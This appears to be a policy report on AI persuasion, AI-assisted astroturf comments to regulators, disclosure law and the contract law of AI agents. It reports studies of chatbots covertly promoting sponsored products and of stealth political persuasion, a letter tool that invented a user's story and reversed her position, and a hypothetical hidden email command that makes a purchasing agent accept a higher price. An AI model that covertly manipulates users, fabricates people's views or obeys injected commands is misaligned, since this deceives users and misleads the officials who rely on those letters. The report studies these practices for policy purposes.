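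The AI's advantage came mainly from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced nearly 300 words almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt the AI had lied. A regulator that relies on public complaints would therefore miss most of the false claims a firm's agent makes. The firm is better placed to catch them because it can check the agent's messages before or after they go out.

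### From opinions to signatures and purchases

Someone may come to like a candidate more and still vote for the other one, or not vote at all. Lin and colleagues therefore analysed people's likelihood of voting and their choice of candidate separately, though they measured both through survey answers rather than actual votes.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. AI systems asked participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, which required entering their name and email address on another website. The AI conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

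The version of the AI that gave people facts about the issue changed the most opinions but won the fewest signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A version that mixed techniques, including emotional appeals and concrete plans for signing, raised it by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A firm that wants a regulator to receive many comments may therefore gain more by mobilising its supporters than by converting its opponents.

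AI systems can also persuade people to give money. When Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, they gave about 21 pence more on average than after a neutral conversation. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by about 7 pence.

An AI shopping assistant can favour one product while appearing to give neutral advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias have a score of zero.

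| How the books were presented | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

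The effect of the labels was too small to rule out chance. The chatbot was less effective when it hid its purpose, but people still chose sponsored books at nearly twice the rate they did with the search page, and few people noticed the purpose. Participants did not pay for the books, so the experiment measured choices, not spending. When offered $1 in place of their book, people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points.

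### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In nearly all these studies, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built an assistant that resembled ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 US voters to use it. For the first four weeks, it had no instructions to argue about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their opinion of basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. At the end, some of those who had used the normal version had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

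The hidden persuasion raised support for the side it argued by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, while the single open conversation raised it by 21 points. On the researchers' more sensitive three-question scale, the hidden persuasion probably did have an effect, but it was a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

One reason was that the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. But people who were likely to see more mentions were no more persuaded. A passing remark may be much less persuasive than a full argument. Participants also rated the biased assistant as less neutral and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried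 this could lose customers.

Hidden promotion may have worked better in the bookshop experiment because someone who asks an assistant to recommend a book has already raised the subject and is about to choose. Few of Velez and colleagues' participants had asked for advice about basic income. Firms may therefore find it easier to steer people who come to them with a decision to make than to change the opinions of people who haven't asked for advice.

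### AI text messages in the 2026 campaigns

In the 2026 US elections, campaigns tried to start text conversations between voters and AI agents. A campaign loads a candidate's biography, policies and past remarks into a vendor's system, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. The agent answers questions within seconds and records what each voter cares about, which the campaign can use in later messages.

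Convos, one of the vendors, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that target. Deseret News (2026) quotes Convos co-founder Tom Carroll as saying that anyone who gets a text can reply to the number for the rest of the campaign. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used it to reach more voters than his staff and volunteers could.

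The best figures on how often people reply come from the April 2026 election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. A group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 1%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Some replies may have been requests to stop the texts.

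Another vendor, Vector Political, told NPR that 5 to 10% of people respond to its texts and that 10 to 20% of respondents exchange ten or more messages. It also reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about 1%. The figures are compatible if the company counts only the longer exchanges as conversations.

None of these figures shows whether the texts changed any votes. Taylor won easily, but she might have done so without them. To find out, a campaign could withhold the texts from a random group of voters and later compare the two groups' opinions or turnout.

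Some in the industry do not want to use chatbots to talk to voters. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win organises for progressive causes, told NPR that a chatbot could give voters false information, or that someone could lead it to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. Others object that voters may not know they are talking to software, and some states now require campaigns to tell them.

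### What a changed mind costs

Whether AI conversations are worth the money depends on the cost per changed mind, which is the cost per conversation divided by the share of people it persuades. Suppose the water-heater maker's agent texts voters about the efficiency rule, at invented prices of 3 cents for each opening text and another 50 cents for each conversation. For the share of people persuaded, this example uses the 21 points from Velez and colleagues' open conversation.

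1. If everyone replies, a conversation costs $0.53, and a changed mind costs $0.53/0.21, or about $2.50.
2. If one person in 100 replies, as in Wisconsin, the firm must send 100 texts to get one conversation. The conversation then costs $3.50 and a changed mind about $17.
3. If only one in 1,000 replies, the conversation costs $30.50 and a changed mind about $145.

The second figure, $17, is still low, but it holds only if voters who answer a text are as easy to persuade as people in a paid study. If the conversation persuades only 5% of those voters, the cost rises to $70.

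Chen and colleagues included the cost of getting voters' attention in their own simulations, and estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with AI chatbots and $100 with ordinary campaigning. They also concluded that a campaign could expand the ordinary methods much more easily. In Wisconsin, for example, even if all 10,000 replies had led to full conversations and 21% of those had changed the voter's mind, the campaign would have persuaded about 2,100 people, or one for every 520 it texted. That could decide a very close election.

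### Will the effects be large outside the laboratory?

Those who expect large effects point out that, with AI, the number of persuasive conversations no longer depends on how many trained people are willing to hold them. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* notes that US campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 cycle, and argues that cheap chatbots could let poorly funded campaigns offer personal contact that used to require a large staff. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with the AI was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

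Sceptics doubt that enough people will talk to AI chatbots for the technology to change many opinions. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that, outside experiments, it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots". People seldom bring up politics with AI assistants on their own. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

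The effects also fade. About a third of the effect that Lin and colleagues measured remained after more than a month, and 36 to 42% remained after one month in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. In the study that tested expert persuaders, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when participants were asked again five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. At that rate of decay, the $17 in the texting example becomes more than $110 for each person whose opinion stays changed for several months. This matters less to a campaign that texts voters in the last week before an election than to a firm that wants lasting opposition to a rule.

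Rival messages could weaken the effects further. Most experiments compare one-sided persuasion with no persuasion, but in a real campaign the other side can use AI agents too. If both sides' agents are equally good, much of the effect may cancel out. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that influence could then pass to the developers, who decide which positions their models will argue for.

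There is little sign so far that people dismiss everything an AI tells them, though they might learn to. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot was just as persuasive when it introduced itself as an AI as when it claimed to be human.

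## How do firms use AI to influence regulators and the public, and what must they disclose?

Firms have long paid consultants to send regulators large numbers of letters from ordinary citizens, and some of those consultants now use AI. In the cases journalists have uncovered so far, people chose the target and the message, while software found senders, drafted letters or delivered them. None of these cases shows an AI agent running a campaign by itself. US lawmakers wrote most disclosure rules for elections, sales or direct contact with officials, so a firm that campaigns against a regulation can often keep its name off the messages.

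### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The best-documented case involves water heaters. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules that favoured electric heaters over gas ones. The rules would have set manufacturers sales targets for electric models and charged them a fee on each gas appliance, starting at $50 for a water heater. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Items on the board's agenda usually attract a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

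*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a *Los Angeles Times* investigation reprinted by Government Technology, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that sells an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick to oppose the rules. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had used its own database to contact more than half a million people in the region. If nobody sent more than one email, about 4% of those contacted took part.

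The district's staff doubted that all the senders were real. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the emails. Only five replied. Two confirmed sending a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. Staff also found several emails sent from one CiviClick address under different people's names. Another email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had drafted.

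The district rightly said that five replies were too few to draw a definitive conclusion. Assuming the 172 people were typical of all the senders, anywhere from about 350 to nearly all of the 20,000 emails were forged, depending on how many of the people who didn't reply had really written theirs. People who learn that an email was forged in their name may also be more likely to reply than people who remember sending one.

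It is not clear that AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick's website offers AI help with custom letters, and the newspaper's first report suggested that the company had used it here. Clevinger has since denied this, though he confirmed that clients can use AI to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is highly sceptical of the denial. Whether or not AI was used, the known facts fit a mailing operation run by people, and Clevinger called the outreach "grueling work".

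Nobody has said publicly who paid for the emails. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about the client or the cost. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra. Sempra owns Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. This connection does not prove that either company paid.

Klink said the campaign informed people about costly rules that the district had explained badly, and made it easy for them to contact the board. He said it was part of a wider effort against the rules by almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups. But in a sponsored article, he credited the platform with "the ultimate difference" and said CiviClick had guaranteed its results in advance.

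A consultant has reasons to exaggerate his influence, but people inside the agency also told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly affected the decision. Two changed votes would have reversed it. The board was under other pressure too. The US Attorney in Los Angeles had threatened a legal challenge, and in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people also joined the board meeting, many of them worried about cost. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026), a post on an environmental law blog, judged that everyone who commented at the meeting was a real person.

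Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate possible fraud. No formal investigation had begun by mid-March 2026, according to Takemura. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* describes a similar request from 22 state and local officials. No prosecutor appears to have announced a finding since.

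### Letters that misstate their senders' views

At least ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area have denied writing emails sent in their names to board members of the regional air district. Speak4, a platform that advertises its use of AI, sent the emails for the Common Sense Coalition, an industry association. The Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron, backs the coalition.

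A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request, and the *San Francisco Chronicle* found the ten denials, according to the Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). The emails went privately to board members, so supporters of the rules had no chance to answer them. The emails contained demands that the district study the rules' economic effects, which it already does. The Sierra Club opposes the coalition and calls this an AI campaign, but its account does not establish what AI did or who forged the letters.

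AI clearly did write letters in a 2026 campaign over Paramount's plan to buy Warner Bros. Discovery. California and 11 other states had sued to block the merger. In August a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities sent Californians text messages warning that Paramount might leave the state, and its website offered to help them write to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Antell (2026), in *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, describes what happened when she tried it:

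1. The website suggested that she describe a time when she or someone close to her had lost a job or struggled for money.
2. She instead typed one line thanking Bonta for working to block the merger.
3. Moments later, a draft appeared in her email account over her name. It recalled a struggle to find work that she had never mentioned, and urged Bonta to drop his opposition.
4. The draft would reach Bonta only if she pressed send.

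Antell works in documentary film, opposes the merger and was testing the tool, but she took screenshots. The software came from Influent, whose founder, Tanner Kelly, also co-founded the group and is a registered lobbyist. Kelly says that the letters are "AI-assisted" and that the tool helps people tell their real stories. He later told Antell that her experience had exposed something that should not have happened and that the group had strengthened its safeguards. The Contrarian reported that the tool then stopped accepting responses. Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026) reports that the group denies that Paramount funds it directly but has not disclosed who does.

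On the delegation scale used for the steel agent, Influent's tool acts after approval. It chose the argument and even the position, but a person still had to send the letter.

An earlier campaign by the same group, supporting surveillance cameras in Knoxville, Tennessee, may have automated more of the work. According to one resident, whose account was reported by The Contrarian, the website generated letters for people whose answers favoured the cameras and sent the letters directly to the county commission.

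### Fake comments before and after language models

People can forge public comments to regulators without AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The FCC received 22 million comments on the proposal, and nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to New York Attorney General figures that Antell cites.

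The Attorney General's 2021 report found that the largest broadband companies had funded a $4.2 million campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments. The organisers hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with offers such as gift cards, but the firms invented people's consent instead, and some copied names and addresses from old marketing data. A college student on the other side used simple software to submit 7.7 million comments under made-up names.

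Several marketing firms paid penalties. The Attorney General took no action against the broadband companies and found no evidence that they knew about the fraud, although the people running the campaign had ignored warning signs. A firm that buys public support through a chain of contractors may therefore benefit from forged letters without knowing enough to be liable for them.

Language models can make each letter to a legislator different. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether US state legislators would notice. They sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,100 legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, a language model that is now very old. They used the response rate to measure whether legislators' offices thought a letter deserved their time. The response rate for AI-written letters was lower by an average of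 less than 2 percentage points, and there was almost no difference on gun control and health policy. The experiment did not test whether the letters changed anyone's vote.

In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, set up a program that submitted 1,001 comments about a health insurance proposal in Idaho to a federal website. The comments were written by GPT-2, an even older model, and made up more than half of the total. People who tried to tell them from genuine ones did no better than guessing. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them. Nobody approved each comment before the program submitted it, so this was closer to autonomous action than the California cases, but Weiss had chosen the proposal and the position himself.

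John Nay tested whether a model could take over some of those choices in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023). He gave GPT-3.5 summaries of bills in the US Congress and descriptions of companies, and asked whether each bill was relevant to the company. When the answer was yes, the model drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes. Its answers about relevance were correct 75.1% of the time. That was only slightly better than the 70.9% it would have scored by always answering "not relevant", but an earlier version had scored only 52.2%. Nay did not test whether the letters would persuade anyone.

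Today's agents could combine these steps. The water-heater maker's agent could check each morning for new proposals, pick the ones that affect the firm, look for sympathetic residents and text them an offer to draft a letter. It could also read opposing comments and adjust its next letters. The vendors that text voters for election campaigns already sell part of this service.

### What changes in cost, variety and detection

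The broadband campaign cost about 49 cents per fake comment. That money was supposed to pay for finding people willing to take part, because copying a form letter costs almost nothing. AI does not make real supporters much cheaper to find, though its messages may persuade some people.

AI makes individual letters cheap to produce. If a person needs ten minutes to write one, 20,000 letters take about 3,300 hours. If a model uses 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per letter and its supplier charges $5 per million tokens, 20,000 letters cost $100.

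Variety makes fake comments harder to detect. Many of the fakes in 2017 were recognisable because they were repetitive. The data scientist Jeff Kao found about 1.3 million net neutrality comments that software had generated from a single template by swapping synonyms into fixed positions. A language model can instead give each sender a different story, vocabulary and even spelling mistakes. An official would count 5,000 copies of a form letter as one organised campaign, but might take 5,000 different letters as the views of 5,000 people.

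Investigators therefore have to rely less on the text and more on how it arrived. The South Coast staff became suspicious partly because one email address had sent messages for several people. Bursts of submissions at odd hours can also be a clue. But most of these signs also appear when an honest campaign sends letters for people who agreed to them, so the district still had to ask the senders.

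### US lobbying registration

No single US rule covers the water-heater maker's comments to the regulator, its social media posts and its texts to voters. Most of the rules below require the firm to disclose either who paid or that AI was involved, but not both.

| Rule | Does it cover the campaign? | What must people learn? |
|---|---|---|
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | Only if the firm has lobbyists who contact senior officials directly | The firm's name, the issue and its lobbying spending |
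| California's bot law | Not when the target is a regulator's decision | That they are dealing with a bot |
| California's new laws on false comments | Yes, if the campaign impersonates people | Nothing, because the laws forbid impersonation and do not require disclosure |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Partly | That they are dealing with AI or reading its text |
| EU political advertising regulation | Yes, for paid messages to the public | Who paid, how much and which rule is at stake |
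| FTC's proposed statement | Probably not, unless the AI poses as a neutral helper | That the AI puts other aims before the user's |

When a firm tries to influence a federal agency's rule, the main disclosure law is the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. A firm with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. The Act defines a lobbyist as an individual who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time for the client on lobbying. A contact counts only if it is with a member of Congress, congressional staff or certain executive officials, most of them senior.

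The agent's comments would not count, because the Act exempts replies to a published request for comments. Texts that urge voters to write to the regulator would not count either. In 2007 the Senate removed a provision from an ethics bill that would have made organisers of paid grassroots campaigns report their spending. The Act defines lobbyists as individuals, so an AI agent cannot be one. A firm whose software does most of the lobbying work may have no employee who reaches the one-fifth threshold.

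Some states require more disclosure. California requires firms to report their spending on influencing state legislation or regulation if it reaches $5,000 in a quarter, including money spent urging others to contact state officials. A firm that already has to register federally must also name itself, so a determined journalist could find out that it lobbied on water heaters. The recipient of a text message still could not tell that the firm had paid for it.

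### California's bot law and its new laws on false comments

California has required some bots to identify themselves since 2019. According to *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, a person may not use a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the message and encourage a commercial sale or "influence a vote in an election".

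A vote by an air district's board is not a vote in an election, so the firm's agent could message residents about the rule without triggering the bot law. If the same rule went to a public ballot, the law could apply, but the firm could comply by having the agent say that it was a bot, without naming the firm.

SB 1159, the bill in that analysis, responded to the South Coast case. It passed both houses without a vote against it and became law on September 30, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*, 2026). California bills of this kind take effect on January 1, 2027, according to CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce. SB 1159 forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a person submitted information to a government agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). It also makes clear that an AI system is not a "person" or a "member of the public" under the state's main laws on public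 participation.

The water-heater maker's agent therefore may not invent a worried homeowner or impersonate a real one. But the word "knowingly" could protect the firm if no one knew the agent was doing so, the same scienter problem as in the copper market. The ban also applies only to AI, so if CiviClick did not use AI, as Clevinger says, SB 1159 would not have covered its emails even if they had been forged.

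A second new law, AB 1736, avoids that problem because it applies no matter what tool the campaign uses. California already barred lobbyists and lobbying firms from faking public support or opposition, and from writing to state officials in the name of an invented person, or of a real person without their consent. AB 1736, which the governor signed in July 2026, extends the ban to "lobbyist employers", according to the Assembly Elections Committee (2026). LegiList's *AB 1736* (2026) defines these as firms that employ a lobbyist or hire a lobbying firm. Breaking the ban is a misdemeanor. A company that hires only a public relations consultant may escape it. Because the law concerns messages to state officials, it may also not protect a regional board like South Coast's.

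### The EU's rules on AI labels and political advertising

Now suppose that the firm also sells heaters in Europe and campaigns against a similar EU rule. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on August 2, 2026, would affect the campaign in three ways:

- The company that provides the agent must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This covers a text conversation with a voter.
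- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to give systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to comply.
- A firm that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. The duty falls away if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

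The water-heater maker could avoid labelling its social media posts by having an employee review them. A letter sent privately to a regulator probably does not count as "published". A hidden mark in plain text may not survive editing or copying. Article 50 also does not require the firm to disclose that it paid for the message.

The EU's regulation on political advertising fills much of that gap. It has applied in full since October 10, 2025, and covers elections and referendums as well as paid messages designed to influence "a legislative or regulatory process". A firm's in-house campaigns can count too. The firm's posts and texts would have to be labeled as political advertisements, name the firm as sponsor and identify the rule at stake. A linked notice must give further details, including the amount spent. The firm would need people's explicit consent to use their personal data to target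 them online.

The regulation does not cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity. If the agent persuaded a resident to write to the regulator, its message to the resident would need a label, but the resident's letter probably would not. The regulator could therefore receive many letters with no sign that the firm had prompted them. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in 2025 because of the cost of compliance, which may push campaigns towards private messages that outsiders find harder to monitor.

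### The FTC's proposal on steering AI systems

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, is considering a different kind of disclosure. It published a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026 and took public comments until July 31. The proposal covers AI companies that steer their systems towards aims users do not expect, which the FTC (2026) argues could break the existing ban on deceptive business conduct. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the possible motives listed in the proposal include profit and a wish to shape public opinion. A company could comply by telling users clearly and repeatedly that its system puts certain objectives ahead of their requests.

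The FTC's proposed policy statement is partly aimed at states. In it, the agency argues that laws such as Colorado's AI Act could lead companies to distort their systems' answers, and that federal law overrides state laws that require deception. The statement would only explain how the FTC reads the law, so courts could disagree.

An agent that openly argues for the water-heater maker would probably not be deceptive in this sense, because voters who receive its texts have not asked it for neutral help. The proposal would matter more if the firm paid the developer of a popular assistant to favour gas heaters in its answers, much like the hidden promotion in the bookshop experiment. The proposal also comes close to describing Influent's tool, which took a user's message and wrote the opposite. But the FTC would have to show that the tool misled people as consumers of a product or service, and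 a free tool for political letters may fall outside the agency's authority.

### Free speech and help for real citizens

Any rule that sorts genuine comments from artificial ones gives officials power over who gets heard. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, two California groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed SB 1159 for this reason. They feared that an agency could declare that a critic was an AI and ignore a comment or a request for records. Officials might have to question people to find out whether their comments are genuine, although California's open-meetings law lets people comment under an alias.

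The groups also argue that real people have good reasons to use AI. Reporters and researchers may want to send records requests to many agencies at once. The committee itself pointed to people with disabilities who might not otherwise take part. A couple in the UK built a service called Objector after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours fighting a planning application. It scans applications, ranks possible grounds for objection, and drafts letters and speeches. Most residents cannot afford to hire lobbyists for this work, as large firms can.

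Legislators accepted part of this argument. SB 1159 as passed lets people use AI for their own dealings with an agency, as long as they do so about as often as an ordinary person would. The bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, was more worried about small local governments. He asked how officials could find "three or four real human beings" among 30,000 automated comments in 48 hours, according to KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026).

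US free-speech law gives governments more room to require disclosure from paid campaigners than from individual citizens. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in the case of a woman who had handed out her own. But in 1954 it upheld a registration requirement for people paid to lobby Congress, and its reasoning extended to letter-writing campaigns that lobbyists had artificially stimulated. A rule requiring the water-heater maker to put its name on the messages it pays for would therefore be easier to defend than one requiring every resident to prove their identity.

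### Checking who sent a comment

An agency can check identities without publishing them. The South Coast district is considering a secure portal for comments. An agency could also send each person a link and count the comment only once they confirm it. That would probably have stopped many of the Speak4 emails whose supposed authors had never agreed to them, unless the campaign also controlled the addresses it gave. Requiring confirmation would also discourage some genuine commenters, such as tenants who fear their landlord or people who don't trust the government with their details.

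Checking a random sample of comments would burden fewer people. If 5% of the comments are forged, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one forgery. But at the South Coast district's response rate of about 3%, staff would have to contact roughly 2,000 people to hear from 60, and those who answered might not be typical.

SB 1159 allows agencies to use the free AI-detection tools that another California law requires large AI developers to provide. These tools are of limited help because that law requires them only for audio, images and video, and almost all the disputed comments were text.

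None of these checks would have caught Antell's letter. She was a real resident, the draft was in her own email account, and she could have confirmed it with one click, even though the software had made up her story and her opinion. To prevent that, the agency or the law would have to set standards for the tool, such as requiring it to show users what it has added and never reverse their position.

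Agencies can also make the number of comments matter less. Under US federal law, an agency has to respond to the significant points commenters raise, but 20,000 emails making the same point do not oblige it to change a rule. If the water-heater maker's agent finds a real error in the regulator's cost estimates, one comment in the firm's own name should be enough. But elected board members have good reason to care how many of their constituents object, so they remain the more tempting target.

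## Who is bound by a deal that an AI agent makes?

A deal that an AI agent makes usually binds the firm that uses the agent, even if no employee saw the terms. US law has allowed for this since about 2000, and a United Nations model law from 2024 takes the same approach. If the agent makes a mistake or exceeds its mandate, whether the firm can get out of the deal depends mainly on what the other side knew, which is hard to establish when the other side is also a program.

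### Agreement without anyone reading the terms

A contract requires agreement, usually an offer from one side and an acceptance from the other. Courts judge agreement by what a reasonable person would have understood from each side's words and conduct, not by what each side privately thought. A contract therefore normally binds someone who signs it without reading it.

The same test applies to machines. In 1971 an English court had to decide when a driver had made a contract with a car park that used an automatic ticket machine. Lord Denning, one of the judges, reasoned that the owner made the offer through the notice at the entrance and the driver accepted it by driving up to the machine, so nobody at the car park had to know he was there.

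In the steel negotiation, the relevant conduct is the water-heater maker's decision to connect the agent to its email and ordering system and tell it to renew the contract. The supplier sees an order with the firm's signature and can reasonably take it as the firm's own. But unlike a car park owner, who chooses the price on the notice, the firm chose only a goal and some limits, and the model produced the terms. Lawyers therefore still debate whether an order that nobody expected expresses the firm's will.

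### What the US statutes settle

Under the federal E-SIGN Act, in the U.S. Code chapter *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a court may not reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". An action is attributable to a person or firm when the law treats it as their own. The Act does not explain when a court should treat software's actions this way, and Baker McKenzie reads it as leaving courts room to decide.

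The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, goes further and provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. A message is attributable to a firm if it was the firm's act, and the official comments treat the acts of its software, which they call a tool, as the firm's own. Their example is a computer that orders goods when it receives certain stock information. The intention required for a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

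The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset rules. They foresaw that later programs might learn from experience, and left the courts to interpret the law accordingly.

UETA also has a rule on errors, which protects people who deal with machines. Suppose the firm's purchasing manager orders from a supplier's automated website and types 1,000 instead of 100. The manager can cancel if the site offered no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, such as a confirmation screen, and if the manager also meets three conditions:

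- The manager tells the supplier about the error promptly.
- The manager takes reasonable steps to return the goods, or to destroy them if the supplier prefers.
- The firm has not used the goods or benefited from them.

The parties cannot remove this protection by contract, but it covers only mistakes by an individual. Under the comments, the same mistake by the firm's AI agent counts as a system error. The ordinary law of mistake then applies, unless the two sides had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and one of them failed to use it. A firm that replaces its manager with an AI agent therefore loses a fairly easy way to cancel a mistaken deal.

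### The UN model law on automated contracting

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. According to UNCITRAL's official guide (2025), the text covers both systems that follow fixed rules and systems whose output is unpredictable, so it includes agents built on language models.

Article 7 deals with attribution:

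1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. A court may not refuse attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

The guide suggests identifying the user by who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. All of these point to the water-heater maker, even if a vendor runs the agent on its own computers. Even when the action is attributed to the maker, it may not have to pay, because other rules may release it from the contract.

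One of those rules could be Article 8, which countries may leave out. Its drafters started from the principle that a firm bears the risk of its system's output, and made a narrow exception. The supplier may not rely on an action by the firm's agent if both of these are true:

- The firm could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The supplier knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it.

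The exception covers outside interference as well as errors. If the supplier hides a command in an email that makes the steel agent accept $960 a tonne, the order is still the firm's under Article 7. But the supplier could hardly claim it thought the firm expected that order.

The first condition may be hard to meet. If agents of this kind are known to misread units, the supplier could argue that a reasonable firm would have expected such a mistake. The firm could reply by citing a remark in the guide that an action is unexpected if the party, had it known, would have refused the deal or insisted on fundamentally different terms.

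### Tool or legal agent?

Both UETA and the UN model law treat software as a tool. Deborah DeMott, who wrote the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, takes the same view of AI agents in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review by Mik (2026), quotes her description of the AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Legal agency requires the consent of two persons, and an agent needs its own assets because it may have to pay for losses. Making software more independent does not make it a person or give it assets.

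Others would borrow from agency law anyway. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in 2011 that courts could treat programs as legal agents without making them legal persons. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law and the economics of principals and agents as frameworks for the problems AI agents raise. For contracts, the attraction is that agency law already has a test for when someone who acts for a firm binds it. The deal binds the firm if the agent had either of two kinds of authority:

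- Actual authority is what the principal has expressly or impliedly allowed. The steel agent's mandate gives it actual authority to buy 1,000 tonnes at up to $900 a tonne.
- Apparent authority exists when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider reasonably to believe that the agent may act. The firm creates it by giving the agent the company's email account and signature.

DeMott accepts that apparent authority could help make a firm liable for a tool that it presents to outsiders as acting on its behalf. The two views therefore often produce the same result.

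| What the steel agent does | If the agent is a tool | If courts borrow agency law |
|---|---|---|
| Signs at $960 a tonne with a supplier that does not know about the $900 ceiling | The deal binds the firm | The deal binds the firm through apparent authority |
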